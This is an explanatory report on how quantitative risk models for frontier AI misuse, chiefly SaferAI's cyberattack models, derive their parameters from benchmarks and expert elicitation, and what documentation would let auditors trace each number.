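# Tracing the numbers in frontier AI risk models to evaluations and expert judgement

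## What a quantitative AI risk model contains

A quantitative AI risk model describes the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm and assigns a number to each step. Most models published since 2025 deal with misuse of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. For example, criminals might use a language model to break into company networks, or a lone attacker might use one to produce a pathogen. The result is an amount of harm over a period, such as dollars lost or deaths per year, usually with a range around it.

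Engineers generally call this kind of modelling probabilistic risk assessment. It came to prominence in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries also adopted it (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*). Much of the recent work on AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Its paper *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of their outcomes. The paper divides modelling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk, such as a system that can write working malware) to a harm (money lost, people hurt). Risk estimation then assigns likelihoods and severities to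 those steps.

### Scenarios and steps

A scenario specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios for SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They classified attackers on a scale from OC1, amateur hacking, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In one scenario, an OC3 group breaks into a small company through an internet-facing application, then demands a ransom.

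Combining every type of attacker with every target and method gives too many scenarios to model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts 560 combinations in the cyber domain alone. The SaferAI team kept the realistic scenarios that have been common in the past and in which they expected AI to make a difference. They acknowledge that this favours familiar kinds of attack over new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with AI-driven worms. A total summed over the chosen scenarios therefore leaves out any risk from the others.

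The next component is the sequence of steps. For cyberattacks, SaferAI takes these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", including gaining initial access, moving from one machine to others on the network, and carrying data out. SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. It treats each tactic as either a success or a failure, so the model can't represent partial results such as a half-completed theft of data.

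Modellers have to judge how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and more likely to match an existing test of AI systems. But a detailed model will miss some routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Two experts may also picture different mechanisms behind the same narrow step, in which case their combined estimates may not match any attack that could happen.

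Modellers have several standard ways to draw the steps and their connections. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an event tree starts from a first event and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard holds. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it, so changing one input, such as a test score, can change the probabilities of many steps. SaferAI uses Bayesian networks with small tree-like pieces inside them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says these networks make causal structure explicit and let modellers update estimates as evidence arrives. It also warns that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

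### The four factors and an invented example

A parameter is any single number or distribution in a risk model. In SaferAI's cyber models the parameters fall under four factors, which multiply:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined years. The number of actors and the number of attempts each makes together give the frequency of attacks. SaferAI keeps the two numbers separate because AI could raise that frequency either by drawing in people who would not otherwise have attacked or by letting existing attackers strike more often.

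Each parameter needs at least two values. The baseline is its value when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. The other is its value when they have access to a system of a stated capability, and the change between them is the uplift. The same word serves for the change in the total. (Scenarios in which an AI system itself escapes human control have no AI-free baseline, so the comparison works differently there.)

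The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year, that 5% of attacks succeed, and that each successful attack costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attacks, 50 successes and an expected loss of $10 million a year. Now suppose the groups get an AI system that helps a little with everything.

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
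| Actors | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | about $25.3 million | about 2.5 |

Each of the four changes looks modest, but together they raise the total two and a half times. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four values in the "With AI" column were 20% too high, the estimated loss would be roughly double what it should be.

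Murray and colleagues use "volume uplift" for the ratio of attacks launched with AI to attacks launched without it, here 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and "efficacy uplift" for the ratio of the success probabilities, here 1.6. To divide the whole increase among the factors, they take the logarithm of each ratio, since logarithms turn a product into a sum. The success probability then accounts for about half of the invented increase, actors and attempts for about a fifth each, and damage for a tenth.

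The figure of 0.08 therefore matters most, and it needs a stated source. If that source proves unreliable and the modeller goes back to 0.05, the estimate with AI drops from $25.3 million to $15.8 million, with nothing else changed. The other three values and the four baselines also need sources.

A real model has more parameters, because the probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones succeeded. In the invented case, the 0.05 might come from three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. If AI raises only the last of these, from 0.25 to 0.4, the product becomes 0.08. The model now has six parameters with two values each, so an auditor checking the $25.3 million and the $10 million has to trace twelve numbers.

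### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, set out SaferAI's procedure as six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Break each scenario into parameters.
3. Estimate every parameter for the baseline.
4. Select key risk indicators, which are measurable results, usually scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), from which to infer the parameters.
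5. Ask experts what value each parameter would take if attackers had an AI system that reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which samples all parameters at random many times to obtain a distribution for the total.

Such a procedure uses four kinds of evidence. Historical records, such as police statistics, security companies' reports and case studies of past attacks, are mostly used to estimate the baseline. Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, using a benchmark or a simulated network attack. Uplift studies compare people doing a task with and without AI help. They come closest to measuring what the modeller wants to know, but they are expensive, and their results apply to one AI system that newer ones soon surpass. SaferAI therefore worked from benchmarks.

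Judgement is the fourth kind, and it enters almost everywhere. A benchmark score is a fraction of tasks solved, and arithmetic alone can't convert it into a number of ransomware groups or a sum in dollars, so somebody has to judge what it implies. In SaferAI's models, experts imagine an AI system that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then estimate how likely a given attacker with that system would be to complete a given step. A figure like the 0.08 above would then rest on a benchmark, on an expert's reading of what the benchmark means for real attacks, and on the baseline figure the expert saw before answering, so an audit that checked only the benchmark would miss most of the reasoning.

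### The published models

SaferAI released its three papers together in December 2025. Touzet and colleagues argue for risk modelling and review how other industries do it, Murray and colleagues give the six-step method, and the cyber report applies that method to the nine scenarios. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes Bayesian networks as a basis for deciding when cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable, with phishing as its case study. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI in a workbook for assessors. They consider the evidence too thin for exact probabilities, so assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands that each span orders of magnitude.

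Other groups have used parts of the same approach. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts capability evaluation results into estimates of annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, and compares the author's figures with those of six subject experts and five experienced forecasters. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, follow SaferAI's method but combine actors and attempts into a single volume of attacks, then scale the result by how openly the developer releases the AI system. They describe their cyber parameters as their own illustrative guesses, and they found too little evidence to produce a defensible number for biological attacks. Loss of control has been modelled this way less often. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on their behaviour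 and checks whether the score predicts failures in contained simulations, because nobody can safely observe the real event.

### Why capability thresholds are not enough

AI companies' safety frameworks already set capability thresholds, which describe what a system would have to be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, for example, covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If evaluations indicate that a system has reached a threshold, the company applies the corresponding safeguards.

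This arrangement leaves the harm unmeasured. A company that adds a filter or restricts access cannot tell how much it has lowered the risk, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it had no initial figure for the risk. The same capability can also lead to very different losses depending on who gets it and how well their targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues write that capability scores belong among the inputs of a risk model, but companies have tended to treat them as the output.

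Anterola and colleagues point out that companies word their thresholds differently and often rely on internal tests, so third parties cannot compare companies or verify that one has crossed its own threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk by the amount of harm, either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A benchmark score can be compared with these limits only after someone converts it into expected casualties or dollars. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls on signatories to model systemic risks, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that there is still no specific guidance on how to present the estimates.

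Other industries have such numerical limits. American aviation rules require a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and the benchmark for damage to a reactor core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. SaferAI's summary of its work for a general audience, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, uses nuclear power as a precedent. The first systematic study of reactor accidents by probabilistic methods, which American regulators published in 1975, drew fierce criticism, and the regulators themselves partly rejected its findings in 1979. Yet it had identified seemingly minor events as the main contributors to risk, and events of that kind led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year. The comparison makes AI risk seem somewhat easier to quantify than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that engineers can break a reactor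 into components and combine their failure rates, whereas a neural network has no such components.

Supporters of quantification also see limits to it. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) recommends numerical estimates where modelling is possible. For some risks, however, it considers the error bars unacceptably large and prefers a systematic description of scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures in their cyber report for decisions at this stage.

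In the discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one reader objected to the decomposition itself, arguing that experts would predict annual damage better if modellers simply asked them for it. An expert who thinks about the total can allow for more attackers adopting a method once it proves profitable, and for defenders spending more as their losses grow. A chain of separate multiplications leaves out such reactions. The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that experts asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind, and that a total alone doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk. They acknowledged that they had not compared the two approaches. The reader still doubted that decomposition improves accuracy. He answered that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, their disagreement has only moved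 into a structure that the modeller chose. He did accept that asking experts to explain their predictions, with explicit models where possible, "has big auditing benefits".

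## The record an auditor would need for each number

An outside auditor of a risk model has to find where each number came from, repeat the calculation, and work out what would change if a source were wrong. This is possible only if the modellers recorded enough. AI risk modellers have no agreed rules about what to record, although nuclear engineers and food-safety assessors do. Nuclear engineers saw early on the problems that arise without such rules.

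### The Reactor Safety Study

SaferAI uses the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a 1975 study of reactor accidents, as a precedent. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one official favoured the project but wondered whether anyone should attempt it before knowing how, because earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes in its history that the team greatly improved the method but had limited data. The executive summary nevertheless presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data supported.

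In response to the criticism, the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis in 1977 to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the basic method sound. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain it understated the error ranges. They also called the study "inscrutable" because a reader could hardly trace any calculation through it in detail.

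The study consisted of a main report, an executive summary and eleven appendices, nearly a foot thick and without continuous page numbers. Lewis and colleagues complained that the main report referred them to one appendix, which referred them to another, and that they never quite reached the final word. They thought an index might have helped. The main report and one appendix also shared about thirty pages, word for word, on common-cause failures, in which one event such as a fire disables several safety systems at once. Another appendix referred readers to both places without mentioning that they were identical.

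Lewis and colleagues considered a report scrutable if "a serious coworker" could understand the technical basis of the material, or reproduce the calculations, without undue hardship, though they acknowledged in a footnote that what counts as undue is debatable. The study failed this test too often, so all the outside reviewers known to the group had trouble finding information and following a line of thought. One reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that more than half remained in the final version. The group recommended that teams doing such studies keep their supporting documents and make them available to responsible reviewers. It accepted that this takes staff and money, but considered it essential to the credibility of the results.

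In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, a campaign group critical of nuclear power, also quotes the commission as saying it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

### What later rules require

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 sets out how far the agency accepts the American technical standard for probabilistic risk assessment. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, publishes a table of positions on individual clauses. The original clause on peer review only suggested what to examine. The corrected wording requires reviewers to cover a set of topics for each part of the assessment and lets them look further. Another correction calls on reviewers to record which specific requirements they checked. Without that record, a reader who learns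 that a model passed peer review cannot tell whether anybody looked at the number in question.

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and both relied heavily on expert judgement. Experts within each study disagreed, and the two studies' average results also differed. The NRC and two other sponsors therefore asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) how such studies should use experts. A main finding of its 1997 guidance (NUREG/CR-6372) was that the procedure a team follows can substantially change the estimated hazard. A reader therefore needs to know the procedure, as well as the experts' final numbers, to understand how an estimate was produced.

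The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018). It is written partly for people who read the project report years later, who should be able to see all the information available at the time, which parts the team used, and how much the team relied on each. SSHAC teams build a logic tree, a diagram that branches at every disputed question, with a weight for each possible answer. They have to justify every branch and weight, and discuss the models they rejected, which in effect received a weight of zero.

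In the most elaborate kind of SSHAC study, each expert builds a separate model and writes a report on it. The team appends these reports to the final document and explains how and why it combined the models as it did. A peer review panel follows the work as it happens. Once the team has settled its model, it gives a fixed description of the inputs to the analyst who runs the calculation, so that nobody changes the model while writing the report. The published results come with sensitivity analyses, which show how much each input matters, and with instructions on what the results may and may not be used for.

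Food safety offers a precedent. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food and animal feed risks for the European Union, published its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* in 2014. EFSA wants systematically reviewed evidence behind every quantitative model, but accepts that such evidence is often limited and that assessors then have to ask experts. Because unaided judgement is often biased, the guidance sets out an elicitation process that runs from problem definition to documentation, and identifies who is responsible for each phase. Sahlin (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, gives EFSA's definition of elicitation as a "systematic, documented and reviewable process" for obtaining probability distributions from groups of experts.

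One of the three protocols in EFSA's guidance comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke, who scores experts on test questions. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Cooke made scrutability a principle of elicitation, which means that competent reviewers must be able to examine the data and the processing tools, and to reproduce the results.

### The parameter record

The parameter record below combines these precedents into ten fields, to be filled in for each number in a risk model. The combination is this report's own, and none of the bodies named in the record prescribes all ten fields.

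| Field | What it contains | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and conditions | The exact quantity, its unit and period, and what it takes for granted about the attacker, the target and the AI system | EFSA makes specifying the question a step of its own |
| Value and distribution | The central value, the range and the shape of the distribution | EFSA's definition of elicitation, which calls for distributions |
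| Kind of source | Historical record, capability evaluation, uplift study, judgement, or a mixture | Lewis and colleagues found expert opinion filling gaps in the data on human error |
| Source, version and location | The document or dataset, its edition, and the page or file | The project database in the NRC guidelines |
| Raw data | Individual results or estimates, before anyone averaged them | Experts' separate reports in SSHAC studies |
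| Step from source to value | The formula, code or argument that turns the source into the number | The Lewis group's test of whether a coworker can reproduce the calculation |
| Who judged, and their interests | Names or roles, expertise, employer, financial stake | The Lewis group's remarks on who did and who reviewed the reactor study |
| Reasons and dissent | Why this value, on what assumptions, and who disagreed | SSHAC's rules on rejected models and differences between experts |
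| Reviewer and changes | Who checked the number, against what, and what changed | The nuclear standard's rules on peer review |
| Date, expiry condition and dependent results | When the team set the value, what would make it out of date, and which results use it | *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* on triggers for updating |

A number's definition can easily be ambiguous. In the invented model of the previous section, AI raised the chance of success at the third step of an attack from 0.25 to 0.4. Two experts could both answer 0.4 while one is thinking of a single try and the other of a group that keeps trying for a week. They would be estimating different probabilities, so their agreement would not support the figure. EFSA lists framing the question among the major challenges of elicitation.

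The record includes a field for interests because of two things Lewis and colleagues noticed about the reactor study. One team had a narrower range of opinion than scholars generally, and stated less uncertainty than a broader team would have. Also, a large share of the people competent to review the study worked in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". AI developers employ many of the people who know most about frontier systems, so an auditor has similar reasons to ask who is paying an expert. The same concern applies to reviewers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted no organisation to audit a developer to which it also provides services.

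In AI risk models, the hardest field to fill in will usually be the one that explains how the modeller got from the source to the value. When a police record gives the number of ransomware cases in a year, the modeller copies it or divides it by another number, and anyone can check the division. If an expert judged what a benchmark score implies for real attacks, the field has to contain the expert's argument, because an entry that just says "expert judgement" identifies only the kind of source.

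A value can also go out of date while its source remains sound. Suppose the experts who gave 0.4 assumed that small companies keep their backups on the same network as everything else. If insurers start to insist on separate backups, the estimate becomes wrong, even though the benchmark and the experts' notes have not changed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* therefore proposes a system that tracks the assumptions under each parameter, the evidence for them, and the confidence they deserve. These assumptions include how often attackers try a given scenario, how much expertise each step takes, how well defences work, and how much an AI system's capabilities help in real operations.

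Whoever maintains the model would then watch for news that undermines one of these assumptions, which could come from threat intelligence, incident databases or logs of how attackers use AI systems. The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought that a change in the evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed calendar alone was not enough. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack campaign or a new evaluation result would each justify an update. In the parameter record, the assumptions and the confidence in them belong with the reasons, and the triggers belong in the expiry condition. "Review when an AI system solves the hardest tier of the benchmark" is a better expiry condition than "Review in 2027", because it names an event to watch for and the value may become invalid well before 2027.

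Records like this take time to compile. The small invented model needed twelve numbers, so ten fields for each would make 120 entries, and real models are far larger. Modellers can share entries between parameters that rest on the same source and put most of the work into the parameters that matter most. EFSA includes sensitivity analysis in the step where assessors decide which parameters need formal elicitation. An auditor can use the same analysis to decide where to begin, because a gap in a parameter's record does little harm if doubling the parameter barely changes the total.

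### The three tests

An auditor tests the finished record in three ways. The auditor traces back from a number in the model to its source, recomputes both a single parameter and the total from their inputs, and traces forward from a source to list everything that would change if it were withdrawn.

| Test | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace back | The auditor can open the exact version of the source and see the raw data or individual judgements | The auditor can identify the source, but not its version or the raw data | The modellers name no source, or only a kind of source |
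| Recompute | The auditor gets the published figure, allowing for rounding and random sampling | The auditor has to guess a missing choice, or can reproduce only part of the figure | The inputs or the method are missing |
| Trace forward | The auditor can list every affected parameter and result, and calculate the new values | The auditor can list the affected items, but not calculate all the new values | Nobody can tell which results depend on the source |

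The grades should stay separate, because adding them up would let a good one hide a bad one. A modeller who publishes a spreadsheet of unexplained numbers will do well on recomputing the total but fail on tracing the numbers back to their sources. A team that cites every source but keeps its code private will have good tracing but a total that nobody else can recompute. Both would get the same middling combined score, though the modeller has to find sources and the team only has to release its code.

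Each grade also depends on what the auditor can see. If a developer shows its raw evaluation results only to a government institute, the institute may grade "trace back" as met, while a journalist can only grade it as partly met. An audit should therefore state the auditor's access next to the grade.

Tracing forward needs more planning than the other tests, because modellers tend to record where a number came from but seldom where it was used. Simplifying a model can also make a number's effect harder to trace. SSHAC logic trees sometimes grow so large that analysts merge several branching points to save computing time. The NRC warns that a sensitivity analysis can then no longer show what each branching point contributed. Similarly, an AI risk modeller who combines three attack steps into one probability loses the information about what each step contributed.

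### An example record

The record below is for the 0.4 in the invented model. All the details are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition and conditions | Probability, per attempt, that a criminal group encrypts a small company's main file server, given that it has already broken in and obtained an administrator's password. The group uses an AI system that solves benchmark tasks up to level 4 of 5. The company's backups are on the same network. |
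| Value and distribution | 0.40. Beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 4 and 6, which gives a 90% range of about 0.17 to 0.66. |
| Kind of source | Judgement, informed by a capability evaluation |
| Source, version and location | Benchmark version 1.2, results file of 3 March 2026; elicitation workbook, sheet 7 |
| Raw data | Experts A to E gave 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.60 |
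| Step from source to value | Unweighted mean of the five estimates. The modeller chose the width of the distribution. |
| Who judged, and their interests | Five specialists in responding to attacks. E works for a company that sells AI-based defences. |
| Reasons and dissent | A to D think the group would still need a skilled person when its tools fail. E expects the AI system to repair the tools. |
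| Reviewer and changes | An outside reviewer asked for the condition about backups. B then went from 0.48 to 0.33, which lowered the mean from 0.43 to 0.40. |
| Date, expiry condition and dependent results | 10 March 2026. Review if an AI system solves level 5 tasks or if companies begin to separate their backups. Used in the probability of success (0.08) and the expected loss with AI ($25.3 million). |

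The record meets the trace back requirement, provided the files exist and the auditor can open them. It only partly meets the recompute requirement. The five estimates add up to 2.00, so the mean is 0.40, but the record gives no rule for choosing the distribution's width. Another modeller could have chosen parameters of 8 and 12, which give the same mean and a much narrower range.

As an example of tracing forward, suppose the auditor excludes E's estimate because of E's employer. The mean of the other four is 0.35. The probability of a successful attack becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.07, and the expected loss with AI falls from $25.3 million to about $22.2 million. This calculation takes a minute, but the auditor couldn't do it with only the mean of all five estimates.

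A withdrawn benchmark is harder to handle. The experts relied on it for their estimates, so the modeller might return this parameter to its baseline of 0.25, which reduces the loss to $15.8 million. But the auditor also has to search the other eleven records for the same benchmark. If the rise from 10 to 12 attempts per year was also based on it, that value returns to 10 and the loss falls to $13.2 million. The "trace forward" requirement is therefore met only if the other records exist.

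### A traceable number can still be wrong

Passing all three tests does not make a number correct. The Reactor Safety Study contains an example. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama knocked out several safety systems. Seven of eleven pressure-relief valves failed early in the fire, and the remaining four failed after about five and a half hours, by which time the reactor was boiling off its coolant more slowly. The study estimated the chance that those four would have failed sooner, when the danger would have been greater. It assumed that the valves failed at random with an average life of 5.5 hours, which makes the chance of failure before 5.5 hours 1 − e^(−5.5/5.5), or about 63%.

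The 63% is easy to reproduce with a calculator, but it depends on the assumption that the valves failed at random, and they did not. They ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which emptied because the operators had used the valves so often. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on a full tank would have roughly one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next. A good record could not have made the figure correct, but it would have stated the assumption of random failure clearly, so that somebody who knew the valves could object to it.

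A number that nobody can trace may still be right. Lewis and colleagues wrote that being unable to follow a calculation does not prove it faulty, although it does nothing to create confidence. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk of an accident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the group's findings with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute. It reports general agreement on most issues but argues that the study's risk figures were most likely too pessimistic, a disagreement that better page numbers and an index would not have settled.

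A complete record does not make a number more accurate. Anterola and colleagues describe the cyber parameters in their model as illustrative guesses, and the parameters would still be guesses if all ten fields were completed for each one. A full record may even do some harm if readers take its length for evidence. Lewis and colleagues advised that where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of what they know, without pressure to give a figure where they can only set bounds. A modeller should likewise be free to enter a broad range under "value", or to write that no defensible value exists.

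### Whether nuclear practice carries over to AI

Many researchers doubt that methods from nuclear engineering suit AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* states that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance the ways a system fails, whereas general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. A neural network also lacks the separate components of a reactor. Touzet and colleagues add that the network's developers, who fit enormous numbers of variables to data, have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. A pump's failure rate remains informative as long as the plant uses the same kind of pump, but an AI company may replace its system within months, and the new one may behave differently.

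This is a strong objection to borrowing failure rates and fault trees, but a much weaker one to borrowing the rules on documentation, because those rules developed where data were scarce. The earth's crust isn't built from tested components either, and the NRC explains that earthquake studies depend on expert judgement because the geology is complex and the data are limited. EFSA gives the same reason for turning to experts on food. Even the reactor study began with an untried method and incomplete data.

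Records of how a number was produced matter more when data on outcomes is scarce. An insurer with a long history of flood data can test a model against past floods without knowing how the modeller arrived at it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened, and that waiting for them in order to check the models would defeat the purpose. Until there are outcomes to compare, an outsider can examine only the evidence and reasoning behind a number, and only if somebody wrote them down.

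This reply answers only part of the objection, because a parameter record exists only for parameters that are in the model. The Reactor Safety Study did not present fire as an important cause of accidents, and Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They accepted that no such model can be complete in a mathematical sense, but they wanted reasonable assurance that the analysts had left out only small contributions. That assurance is harder to give for AI, and perfect records for every step of nine attack scenarios would contain no information about a tenth that the model omits. An auditor therefore also needs a list of the scenarios the modellers considered and dropped, with their reasons, much as earthquake specialists have to explain why they gave some models no weight.

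## Capability evaluations as a source of probabilities

Converting a benchmark score into a probability requires judgement. If an AI system solves 55% of a set of hacking puzzles, that does not mean that 55% of real attacks using it would succeed, because the puzzles are self-contained and no security team is defending them. Modellers therefore need a mapping, a rule that gives a parameter's value for each level of performance.

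### The Cybench pilot

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. Each task has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a March 2025 pilot study in which cybersecurity experts turned Cybench results into probabilities. The study covered one step of an attack on a large American company. A criminal group has already got in through targeted phishing emails and now has to develop and deploy malware. The researchers told the experts that the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had estimated in a separate study. For each of five Cybench tasks, taken in order of difficulty,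 the experts then estimated the group's chance of success with a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

Nine of the twenty invited experts attended the two-hour online workshop, and two of them left halfway through. The team later excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. The estimates for the three hardest tasks therefore come from only five people. The experts worked in two groups and had fifteen minutes per task to read a description, give an estimate, discuss it and revise it. The means below come from the final estimates in the paper's appendix.

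| Hardest task the AI system can solve | First solve time | Experts | Lowest and highest estimate | Mean, group A | Mean, group B | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 7 | 25.5% and 30% | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 7 | 27% and 45% | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 5 | 30% and 45% | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 5 | 33% and 60% | 58% | 33% | 48% |
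| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 5 | 38% and 75% | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the easiest task, the estimates barely differ from the baseline. For the hardest task, the three remaining members of group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while both remaining members of group B gave 38%. The overall mean of 58% is far from every individual answer. In a model that multiplies the probabilities of its steps, using group A's mean instead of group B's would nearly double the estimated number of successful attacks.

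The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a system able to solve such hard tasks would help them a great deal. Group B thought competition tasks were isolated problems, whereas writing real malware means handling many connected ones. It also thought few criminals know how to use a language model well. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may come from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world, and they conclude that building more capture-the-flag tests won't help.

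Some of the spread in the estimates came from ambiguity in the question. The experts asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and on the first attempt or after several. First solve time was also an imperfect guide to difficulty. One expert gave a lower estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools because Unbreakable seemed more tedious and called for less creativity, even though the fastest team had taken three times as long to solve it.

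The appendix lists each remaining expert's estimates, often with reasons, so readers can leave out one person and recalculate the mean. It appears to omit the two excluded experts, because its seven rows match the five who finished and the two who left early. Readers therefore can't check how much the exclusion changed the result. The 25% baseline is also hard to trace because the paper cites a study that was still forthcoming.

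### Choosing benchmarks for the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks for their report on nine cyberattack scenarios and used two. They wanted benchmarks that other researchers regarded as credible, whose tasks resembled real attacks, and on which no current AI system scored close to the maximum. They also required fixed scoring, because if another AI system marks the answers, replacing that system can change what the scores mean. The tasks had to be rankable by difficulty so that the hardest task a system solves could stand for its overall capability.

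Most of the 24 benchmarks failed because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model mark the answers. The report gives these reasons for the rejected benchmarks as a group, but neither obviously applies to CyberGym, a rejected benchmark that asks AI systems to find inputs that crash real open-source software. The earthquake guidelines require a team to discuss each model it rejects. An auditor would want the same for each rejected benchmark, since a different choice of benchmark could have led to different probabilities.

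Only Cybench and BountyBench remained. BountyBench consists of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report security flaws. It can test AI systems on detecting, exploiting or patching a flaw, and the SaferAI team used the detection results because detection was the hardest and most relevant task.

Each parameter in the risk models depends on only one of these benchmarks. Murray and colleagues generally used Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. Neither benchmark covers social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or money). The team acknowledges this gap but used the hacking scores anyway, assuming they give some indication of an AI system's other abilities.

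That assumption matters a great deal in the phishing scenario, where an amateur criminal tricks a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account. It has the largest increase in risk from the AI systems of the time. The estimates came from language models acting as experts, and their explanations mention AI's ability to write personalised emails and research the targets. Cybench and BountyBench measure neither ability. The increase may be realistic, but it seems to come from the language models' general knowledge about AI, so a new Cybench score would be weak grounds for changing it.

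Human experts who discussed the ransomware scenario raised a related objection. When AI companies relied mostly on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, a model's abilities tended to improve together, so one that was good at coding was usually good at negotiating too. Companies now put more emphasis on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on particular tasks, so a model can become much better at technical work without getting much better at writing. If the experts are right, hacking scores will become a poorer guide to skills such as negotiating a ransom.

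The choice between the two benchmarks may also affect the estimates. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the parameters estimated from it, or that its five tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty. Asking people to estimate the same parameter from both benchmarks would help to distinguish these explanations. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report such a check on their language-model estimator, whose answers for the two benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that the estimator is consistent across the benchmarks, but human experts might not be.

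### Ranking the tasks

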